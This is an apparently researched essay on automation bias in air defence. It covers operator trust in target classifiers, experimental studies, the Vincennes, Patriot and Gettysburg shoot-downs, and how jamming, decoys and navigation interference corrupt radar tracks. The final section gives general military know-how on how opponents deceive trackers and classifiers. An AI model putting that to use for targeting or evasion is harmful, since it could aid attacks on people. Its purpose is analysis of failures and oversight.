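A drone that is waiting for help makes no further requests, so seven drones can never give the operator more than seven tasks at once. A queue of aircraft tracks can keep growing, because an attacker can send more aircraft while earlier tracks are still waiting. Each track also has a deadline.

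## Relying on the machine too much or too little

An operator who doesn't have time to check every track has to accept some of the software's labels unchecked. Accepting too many lets the classifier's mistakes through, but an operator who accepts too few loses the benefit of a classifier that is often right.

### Five terms for one label

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, define misuse as accepting incorrect advice and disuse as rejecting correct advice. If the software labels a friendly fighter with a broken transponder as hostile, an operator who accepts the label is misusing it. If the track is a real attacker and the operator dismisses the label because the last four hostile labels were false, that is disuse. Both terms describe how a decision turned out, so an operator can misuse a label even after checking it carefully.

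A complacent operator has stopped comparing the system's labels with other evidence, usually because the system has been right for a long time. Complacency does no damage while the labels stay correct, so it may not show up in a record of outcomes.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong output, for instance by firing at track 17 although the screen shows it flying down the friendly corridor. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the software gave no alert, for instance if track 18 is the attacker but is labelled "neutral".

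Calibrated reliance means trusting the system when it is likely to be right and checking it when it is not. An operator might accept the label on a ballistic missile, which few other objects resemble, but check the label on a silent aircraft that has just crossed paths with a friendly one. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) takes a stricter definition from automation research, in which trust is calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. An operator who trusts every system equally would not meet that definition, even when using a good system. The paper also notes that researchers usually measure trust and reliance the same way, by counting how often people follow the system's advice. This count does not distinguish considered acceptance from reflex.

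### Ten hostile aircraft among a thousand

How much trust a hostile label deserves depends heavily on how many hostile aircraft there are. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, and that the classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It then puts a hostile label on 9.5 hostile aircraft and 19.8 others, on average, so the share of hostile labels that are right is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 10}{0.95 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 990} = \frac{9.5}{29.3} = 32\%$$

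The classifier labels 98% of all tracks correctly, but two out of three of its hostile labels are false. A useless program that never labelled anything hostile would be correct on 99% of tracks, so overall accuracy is the wrong figure to give a crew.

The same classifier looks much better in an exercise. If 300 of the 1,000 tracks are hostile, it produces 285 correct hostile labels and 14 false ones, so 95% of its hostile labels are right. A crew that learned to trust the classifier in such an exercise would trust its hostile labels far too much in a quiet sector.

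A human reviewer can remove some of the false labels before anyone acts on them. The table shows what different reviewers would leave.

| Reviewer | Correct hostile labels left | False hostile labels left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Rejects 80% of false labels | 9.5 | 4.0 | 71% |
| Rejects 20% of false labels | 9.5 | 15.8 | 37% |
| Rejects 80% of false labels and 20% of correct ones | 7.6 | 4.0 | 66% |

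The reviewer who rejects only 20% may be just as careful as the one who rejects 80%. The classifier may have flagged an aircraft because it was silent on IFF and heading for the base. The first reviewer opens the track, sees the same evidence, and agrees. He makes the same errors as the classifier, and a second reviewer at the same console would add little. The reviewer who rejects 80% has other sources of information, such as a flight plan or a telephone line to the squadron. Even after his review, four aircraft that are not hostile are still labelled hostile.

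The reviewer in the last row also shows some disuse. This reviewer removes just as many false labels but dismisses about two of the hostile aircraft that the classifier had caught.

### What people do when the software disagrees

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries a simplified version of the reviewer's job. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden. In most of the timed rounds, an adviser gave an opinion after participants answered, and they could keep or change their answer. The survey varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether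 its advice was right.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, those who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% for people with some background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among those who knew least, overconfidence among those with some background, and a more balanced response among those with the most. The result for the last group is less certain because only 25 people answered both questions on AI knowledge correctly. Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. The survey dates from 2022, and public experience of AI has changed a great deal since.

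People deferred far more often in two experiments with simulated drone strikes, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said which mark it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said that it could be wrong, and its opinions were random.

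| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference in the laboratory. The online participants rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. They had no grounds for believing the robot was more capable, though deferring to it would have made sense if it had been. Nobody told them after each round who had been right, so they could not discover that the robot's answers were random, and they could not look at the marked image again. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task did not resemble real target identification and that the participants were untrained. The percentages are best read as a measure of what people do when a confident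 adviser disagrees with them and they have only a faint memory to go on.

In the newest comparison, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the 2022 survey. They focused on the easier rounds, where a participant could work out the answer from the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. These percentages appear to be of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

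The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77% right during practice compared with 52% for the civilians, who did little better than chance. The difference in automation bias remained after adjusting for practice scores. But the cadets took the test three years after the civilians and knew more about AI, and Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove military training caused the difference.

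They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make disuse far more common than misuse. This figure is doubtful because the study seems to count cadets as rejecting the advice when they were right from the start and kept their answer after the AI gave the same one. It counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. The cadets' 516 trials are also about as many as all the AI recommendations they would have received in the easier rounds, which suggests that trials where they already agreed with the AI were not excluded.

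People may also treat a machine's identification differently from its moral judgement. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, compared participants advised by a robot with others advised by a human. Many in the robot group doubted that a program could understand right and wrong, and none described following it blindly. These are their own written accounts, though, and people may not notice when an adviser influences them.

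### Time pressure, experience and stated confidence

A short deadline can reduce the share of false labels a reviewer rejects from 80% to 20%, because collecting outside evidence takes time. In the earlier example of four missiles, the operator had 8.75 seconds per track but needed 12 for a proper check. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* similarly argues that a fighter pilot supervising drones could overlook one mislabeled civilian aircraft when choosing quickly from a list of targets.

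Experimental support for the idea that time pressure increases automation bias is limited. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers somewhat more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined a shorter limit (seven seconds instead of ten) with more hidden features, and they always came last. The survey therefore cannot isolate the effect of time. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that time limits and stress can reduce automation bias as well as increase it. A stressed crew might rely on its own first impression and ignore a correct label.

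In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, participants searched for undersea threats with and without software that pointed out possible targets. They used the cues sensibly whether alert or tired, but the cues did not improve detection when participants were alert. When tired, participants became more confident in their false alarms, so a tired operator's stated confidence may be less useful to a commander.

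Experience only partly protects people from relying too much on the machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
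|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group's accuracy still fell by more than 33 percentage points. The false suggestions were also more frequent than a hospital would tolerate, so the experiment measures susceptibility better than it predicts errors in practice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study with a different pattern, in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Experience can teach someone to recognise a wrong answer, but also to assume that an alarm will always sound when something is wrong.

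Recent failures also affect trust. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) had 11 students supervise a robot. Average trust on an 11-point scale was 7.4 after a success and 6.6 after a failure. The sample was very small, but if two of every three hostile labels prove false, a crew will see failures constantly and may start to dismiss the labels altogether.

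An obvious remedy is to show how likely the software is to be right. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 131 students who chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. A program recommended one and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw each recommendation labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and knew that these labels accurately indicated a 90% or 60% chance of being right.

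The display had no overall effect on accuracy because it reduced one kind of error and increased the other. At high confidence, students accepted 91% of correct recommendations, compared with 87% at lower confidence, but rejected only 64% of wrong ones, compared with 74%. Showing how the program had reached its advice worked better, raising acceptance of correct recommendations from 86% to 91%, though students were no better at rejecting wrong ones.

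Tatasciore and colleagues summarise an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter in which some pilots were shown an aid's confidence in its advice about ice on the aircraft. These pilots showed less automation bias than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability, but many of them rejected all advice marked as low-confidence, even when it was correct.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews a 2020 survey in which a confidence score helped people calibrate their trust but did not by itself improve joint decisions. It also describes a 2022 study in which people decided more accurately when the model appeared more confident than it was. Overstating confidence might offset people's tendency to underuse a good model, but in an air-defence post it would also hide which labels most need checking.

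The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust, and it was a sensible response to what the cadets knew. But the experiment assigned right and wrong advice at random, regardless of how the adviser was described. So while the result shows that cadets pay attention to a claim about testing, it cannot show that their trust matched the adviser's actual accuracy.

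### When following the machine is rational

Much of this research treats deference as a weakness, and there is a serious objection to that. Suppose an operator is right 80% of the time and a classifier 90%, that their errors are independent, and that an aircraft is either hostile or friendly. When the two disagree, the classifier is right in 69% of cases:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 69\%$$

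An operator who always follows his own judgement will then make more mistakes than one who always defers to the machine, so it seems unreasonable to call the second operator biased.

The argument is sound if its assumptions hold, but in air defence they often don't. One assumption is that the classifier is better at the kind of case the operator is facing. Accuracy measured in trials with many hostile aircraft doesn't carry over to a sky full of airliners, and an average over all tracks hides the low accuracy of the hostile labels, only 32% of which were right in the example.

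Deferring to the classifier also makes sense only when the operator has no relevant information that it lacks. If he has just heard that four fighters are returning with a failed radio, his judgment about a silent aircraft may be more reliable than the classifier's output, however good its record. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) point out in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that full automation may not be the best choice when people have information the AI does not. But people may not combine this information well with the machine's. In the paper's experiment with professional radiologists, AI predictions did not improve performance on average.

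Deference makes most sense when the operator cannot tell the machine's good advice from its bad. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, the students' averages imply that they chose correctly about 88% of the time on missions where the program was highly confident. Accepting all its advice would have raised that to 90%. Where the program was only somewhat confident, they chose correctly about 82% of the time, and accepting everything would have given them 60%. Following the program was therefore reasonable when its confidence was high but a serious mistake when it was only moderate, and an accurate confidence value was enough to distinguish the two cases.

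Finally, a label that is probably right is not enough reason to act when one error is worse than the other. In the base-rate example, there are 2.1 false hostile labels for every correct one, so firing on an unreviewed label would be justified only if letting an attacker through were more than 2.1 times as bad as shooting down a non-hostile aircraft. The 69% calculated above is also not enough to decide whether to fire, because it is only the chance that the classifier is right and doesn't account for the consequences if it is wrong.

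Checking also takes time. At 12 seconds each, the crew can review all 29 hostile labels in about six minutes, and examines a false one every 18 seconds on average. The other 971 tracks contain an average of 0.5 hostile aircraft that the classifier missed. Finding one would take about six and a half hours of checking, so a crew has good reason to accept most of those labels. This also makes errors of omission hard to catch, because the missed attacker is among the tracks the crew has no time to check.

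## Aircraft shot down by mistake and what the investigations found

A wrong label does the most harm when a crew acts on it before anyone finds the error. US forces shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a British and an American jet in 2003, and another of their own jets in 2024. The mistake had a different source each time, whether the crew, the software, or equipment faults that prevented friendly aircraft from being recognized.

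### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai with about 290 people on board. The cruiser shot it down with two missiles seven minutes after takeoff.

*Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a powerful radar to computers, displays and missile launchers. Aegis recorded its tracks on tape, so investigators could compare the ship's data with the crew's testimony. The table summarizes the timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). IFF replies come in several modes. Both civil and military aircraft use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode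 II.

| Local time | Ship's recorded data | Crew's reports and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Range 47 nautical miles, Mode III reply | An operator marks the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only Mode III | The identification supervisor reads a Mode II code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters and announces a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The air-warfare officer reports an F-14 and proposes to fire at 20 miles; another officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
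| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Operators report that the aircraft is descending; the captain decides to fire |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet at launch | One operator remembers 7,800 feet |

The Mode II code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor had set his console to pick up IFF replies only from a band of range over Bandar Abbas, and the band did not move with the airliner as it flew away. The weather that day also carried radio signals unusually far. The reviewing officers thought this explanation possible, but nobody could confirm it.

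Another operator then typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screens that the captain used. These screens could not show live altitude, so anyone who wanted it had to read a small text display at a console. One screen also showed the 20-mile-wide civil air corridor as a single line, slightly out of place. The captain believed that airliners kept to the centre line, so an aircraft three or four miles off it looked suspicious to him.

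The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The operator who kept repeating them sat at a console that should have shown a steady climb, and three others also believed that the aircraft was descending. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure of an attack reject data that don't fit. The timeline is also consistent with a simpler confusion. The airliner's track number was 4474 before it was changed to 4131. By 10:22 the old number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots, and one operator called up that number for five seconds. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots, but the identification supervisor remembered 445. A mix-up of track numbers could explain that speed, though neither of the senior officers who reviewed the investigation proposed it.

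Several people could have stopped the shot. The air-warfare officer had the correct altitude on his console but passed on reports of a descent without checking it. When another officer jumped up and suggested that the aircraft was an airliner, the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The task force commander agreed to the engagement on condition that the ship first warned the aircraft, but he had only the ship's report that it was an F-14. On the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, two crew members correctly judged that the track was a civil flight. One remembered telling the officer in charge of the frigate's weapons, who did not recall hearing it. The captain of *Sides* also decided that the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention elsewhere.

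The senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found that the captain had acted prudently on what his crew told him, but might not have fired if he had relied solely on the computer's data. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that unlikely. He argued that without the F-14 label, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

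The captain's behaviour counts against Crowe's view. If Crowe was right, accurate reports would not have saved the airliner, because the crew had treated it as hostile from the start and nothing proved otherwise. But the captain had already held fire at 20 miles, when the aircraft was labelled an F-14, because he wanted electronic evidence to support the label. He decided to shoot only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

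### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the campaign. The other nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles.

The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signals. In a later account, Hawley describes the engagement as permissible self-defence under the rules then in force. The wrong label therefore made the aircraft look like a direct threat to the battery and gave the crew authority to fire. Hawley says little about what the crew saw, so it is unclear from his accounts what on the screens might have exposed the mistake.

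After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before each launch. Crews put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready. Then electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who supervised several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for an engagement, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

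The type of interceptor that Patriot fired switches on its own seeker near the target. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18 instead. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had fired at an aircraft.

In 2007 Hawley wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. His later account describes a false track, which is a different fault. A better classifier or an IFF check could have corrected a wrong label on the jet's own track. With a false track, there was no aircraft at that position to answer an IFF signal, and the jet's own track could have been labelled correctly.

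The tactical director could have prevented the launch by checking the batteries' mode before giving the order. Patriot crews can also abort a missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and an example of hindsight bias.

The assessment should also count the nine successful engagements, which mean the label "missile" was right in nine of 11 cases, or 82%. That is far better than the 32% for hostile labels in the earlier example of a quiet sector. But 11 cases are too few for a reliable error rate, because two errors are statistically compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The 82% also leaves out all the friendly aircraft that Patriot tracked and did not shoot at.

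Those successes were against ballistic missiles, the targets that give people the least time to act. Hawley thinks ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for a person to approve each step, and that a large attack could overwhelm operators who controlled the system too tightly. After the second shoot-down, the Air Force withdrew all engagement authority from Patriot units, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, since there was often too little time to ask permission to engage a ballistic missile. The restriction did no harm only because no more missiles came.

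### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024 local time (21 December GMT), the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea, after the ship's crew mistook both aircraft for anti-ship cruise missiles. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

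Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* reports that the carrier's strike group had spent several hours defending itself against missiles and drones fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Some of the equipment that could have distinguished friendly jets from these weapons had been failing for weeks. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's IFF display sometimes showed stale replies, left replies out or failed to match them with tracks. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was having problems too.

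The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch in the combat information centre changed while the jets were on their way back, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. The jets appeared as "unknown". A missing IFF reply is suspicious only if the system is working, and operators who thought it was working had no reason to discount the missing replies.

Link 16 should have provided a second way to recognise the jets, because friendly aircraft report their positions over it. Air Force Times reports that the link was down that evening from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. GMT, and that the ship launched its missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The link had been back for more than two hours by then, so the outage alone cannot explain the mistake. But investigators also listed a separate fault in the friendly position reports sent over the link.

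People on the cruiser also believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. The strike group had switched some jets from attacking targets in Yemen to intercepting incoming missiles and drones, which surprised *Gettysburg*'s captain. An air-defence briefing before the mission had not reached all the units involved.

At 11:25 a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly aircraft symbols on what others had identified as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes. The cruiser launched both missiles within about a minute, so an order in the third or fourth minute would have come too late to prevent either launch. The delay still mattered because the cruiser had also targeted a third friendly jet, although it never fired at that one.

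The investigators held *Gettysburg*'s captain responsible but found that others had failed too. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. The investigators also concluded that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. The launches were so close together that he would have had to act almost at once.

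### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

In March 2026, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. US Central Command confirmed that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake and that all six crew members had ejected safely. Press reports say a Kuwaiti fighter pilot shot them down, but Central Command did not say in its first statement whether the missiles had come from the air or the ground.

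If the reports are right, a pilot fired the shots, not an operator supervising a battery. The case would then show that friendly fire can happen without an automatic launch mode or a tracker that mislabels aircraft. Nothing more can be concluded yet, because the official statement left out what the pilot's sensors showed and who had authorised the shots.

### The causes side by side

The table leaves out Kuwait for that reason. It combines the two Patriot cases because the published criticism of displays and training covers both.

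| Cause | *Vincennes*, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 | *Gettysburg*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | The crew labelled an airliner an F-14 | The software took a Tornado for an anti-radiation missile and reported a ballistic missile that did not exist | The crew took jets marked "unknown" for cruise missiles |
| Display | The large screens showed the F-14 label but no live altitude | The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, faulted the displays in general | The IFF display was unreliable, and operators did not know it |
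| Link | The correct judgement on *Sides* did not reach the captain | Hawley's accounts describe no link fault | Link 16 had failed repeatedly, and friendly position reports were faulty |
| Training | The ship had top readiness ratings, but one air-defence officer had not completed his qualification | Crews practised fixed drills more than judgement | The cruiser had spent seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group |
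| Command | The captain relied on spoken reports | An order to get ready caused a launch | Nobody ordered a cease-fire for almost five minutes |

Training records alone would not have predicted the *Vincennes* shoot-down. On the way to the Gulf, the captain had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him to strengthen the team, and a less experienced officer took over the vacated post. Crist thought this had removed a check on the operators' reports, but accepted that the captain could not have foreseen it.

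### A crew that cannot overrule the machine

Hawley concludes from the Patriot cases that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The crew has the authority to stop a launch but cannot tell when to do so, so the software's errors go uncorrected.

Hawley traces this to "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate functions without regard to the effect on the people who have to work with them. Operators are then responsible for whatever the software cannot handle. He found that Patriot's developers had paid little explicit attention to what those remaining jobs were, whether people could do them or how to train for them. Operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem and training did not cover it.

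Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were unlikely to be present, but Patriot had to work in crowded airspace. When the Army first fielded Patriot, the official guidance was not to use the automatic mode. Hawley says that this caution faded after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, and that the Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. The official investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question", which is a clear example of automation bias.

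Hawley's account is more than hindsight, because he warned about these problems in a 1992 paper. He recalls an Army investigator telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. But the F/A-18 is an awkward example for his argument, because the batteries were literally in automatic mode and the tactical director overlooked that. Confusion about a system's mode is a different error from approving a bad recommendation.

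A shot that a person approved would be stronger evidence. Kahn and colleagues state in their brief on automation bias that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. Given Hawley's description of the F/A-18 incident, this could apply only to the Tornado. If it does, the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado was formally in the loop, but the software in effect determined the outcome.

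Hawley is no longer sure what adequate training would be, and he now thinks that people are very poor at supervising such systems. This weakens the explanation that inadequate training was to blame. If even good crews cannot do the job reliably, designers have to change the job. The Army added cases like those of 2003 to its courses, yet operational tests after 2003 still produced similar incidents, especially when events departed from the script. However, the courses had not become much longer, so these results do not show whether better training would work.

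The Army also changed the controls. Armed Forces Journal describes a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. This gives commanders the second look they had wanted when they put launchers on standby, without relying on anyone to remember what "ready" will do.

### Army and Navy practice

Aegis and Patriot give crews similar choices about who identifies tracks and whether a launch needs approval. Kahn and colleagues compared how the US Navy and Army used these options to see how organisations contribute to automation bias.

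Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system. In the Navy, several qualified sailors took part in identifying an aircraft, and they could do so manually even when the Aegis combat system was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's practice favoured the system's output, while the Navy's favoured the operator's judgement, and that neither practice prevented disaster.

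The *Vincennes* case fits this account in one respect, because the crew trusted each other's spoken reports over the data on their consoles. But Crowe stressed that Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, so Kahn and colleagues go too far when they say that it correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Its data showed a Mode III reply and a steady climb, which a person had to interpret. Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III, so the reply was weaker evidence than a label saying "airliner" would have been.

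Distrusting the equipment does not necessarily protect friendly aircraft either. The same 1991 manual told sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if it gave no correct IFF reply and time was short. A crew that followed this advice could distrust its IFF system and still shoot at a friendly jet whose transponder was broken.

*Gettysburg* fired a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, and the case does not fit the pattern they had found. The Navy had taught its sailors to question their equipment, but the crew did not know that theirs was faulty. The Navy's investigators blamed, in part, an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Kahn and colleagues also give no number of Aegis engagements to compare with Patriot's 11, so their comparison cannot show which service's approach is safer.

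### Faulty equipment or weak organisation

Another explanation gives more weight to broken equipment and poor coordination between units than to how much crews trusted automation. It fits *Vincennes* least well, because Fogarty found that Aegis had performed as designed. The altitude display was a weakness, but the correct figures were available on the consoles.

The equipment explanation is much stronger for *Gettysburg*. The War Zone reports that a working IFF system would have identified the jets. A senior officer said that the software fault behind the IFF problem extended beyond the Navy's cruisers, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident. But a fault common to many ships cannot by itself explain why *Gettysburg* fired. More than 30 US warships took part in the two years of fighting around the incident.

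The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists only organisational causes for the shoot-down: too little training together, a failure to challenge mistakes on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the group. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. The full investigation, as the press describes it, also documents serious equipment failures.

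Hawley's article in Armed Forces Journal also gives an organisational explanation of the Patriot cases. Hawley thought the trouble lay less in individual pieces of equipment than in the lack of a properly working arrangement for running the air battle, including units outside the battery. In the standby procedure, for example, each part of the equipment did what its settings required, but the director and the batteries understood one order differently.

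On *Gettysburg*, both the equipment and the organisation failed. Operators had noticed the IFF faults during the deployment, but the crew did not report them properly up the chain of command, and the next watch did not know about them. Warning the new operators at handover that IFF was unreliable that night would have taken almost no effort, and they would have known that "unknown" might mean a friendly jet.

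## Supervision under jamming, deception and lost communications

The IFF and data-link failures that misled *Gettysburg*'s crew were accidents. In a contested environment, an opponent can cause similar failures deliberately and time jamming, decoys or a mass attack for the crew's busiest minutes. Rain, worn-out equipment and friendly radars can produce some of the same symptoms, so a supervisor may not know at first whether a fault is deliberate.

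### What interference does to tracks and screens

| What the opponent does | Effect on the tracker | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Jams a radar with noise | Weak echoes no longer exceed the detection threshold | Tracks in one direction coast and then disappear |
| Sends false echoes | The tracker starts tracks on nothing, or attaches false detections to real tracks | Extra aircraft, or a real one in the wrong place |
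| Uses decoys | The tracker follows the decoy accurately | A steady track with the wrong label |
| Attacks in large numbers | Gates overlap, so wrong matches become more likely | More tracks than anyone can check, some with swapped labels |
| Interferes with navigation | A sensor misjudges its own position or heading and displaces every track it reports | Two symbols for one aircraft |
| Cuts a data link | Tracks from other units receive no updates | Stale symbols, or friendly aircraft without labels |
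| Alters what a camera sees | The classifier chooses the wrong label | A confident label on the wrong object |

Noise jamming can make a screen look calmer than usual. A detector with an adaptive threshold raises that threshold as the noise increases. It still reports few false alarms, but it misses real aircraft, and the software eventually deletes their tracks. A supervisor can't tell this from an empty sky unless the console shows how far away the radar can currently detect aircraft in each direction.

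False echoes can create tracks where there are no aircraft. These tracks can look steadier than genuine ones, because real echoes fade from time to time while an artificial signal may be present on every scan. In 2003, accidental interference between radars created a false track, and a Patriot system fired at it. A decoy is harder to expose by radar because it is a real object, so the crew needs another kind of evidence, such as a camera image.

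Navigation interference affects everything a sensor reports. A radar measures bearings relative to the ship or vehicle that carries it, so the system has to know which way that platform is pointing. If the heading is wrong by one degree, an aircraft 100 km away appears to one side of its true position by

$$100\ \text{km} \times \tan 1^\circ \approx 1.7\ \text{km}$$

In the earlier example of duplicate tracks, the software merged two sensors' tracks only if they were within about 1 km of each other. If a second radar has the correct heading, the tracks now fail that test and one aircraft appears as two. At 30 km the displacement is only about 0.5 km and the tracks still merge, so a supervisor who checks the picture against nearby aircraft will find nothing wrong.

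When several radars disagree about an aircraft's position, it appears as a cluster of targets moving at the same speed in the same direction, according to *Registration method for multiple sensor radar*, a US patent. Software can estimate and correct a constant misalignment between two radars by comparing their tracks of the same aircraft. But comparing only two radars can't show which one is wrong, and interference may change the error while the software is still estimating it.

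False satellite signals can also make a receiver miscalculate its position. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* describes a Russian attack drone whose designers added a backup for this reason. The drone matches rivers, roads and forests in its camera images to a stored map. This method can be inaccurate at low altitude, where small drones often fly.

If a lost data link stops a friendly aircraft's position reports from arriving, the screen may look the same as if no friendly aircraft were there. Links also fail without enemy action, so a supervisor who assumes that jamming caused every lost link will sometimes be wrong. Forces News reports that a global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, cut off Ukrainian front-line drone units for more than two hours.

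### Errors that an opponent chooses

An image classifier may rely on a feature that people ignore, so changing that feature can change the label even though the object looks the same to a person. Conversely, CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study, reports that Ukrainian software can see through decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. It adds that the models need continuous updates because opponents keep refining their methods of evasion.

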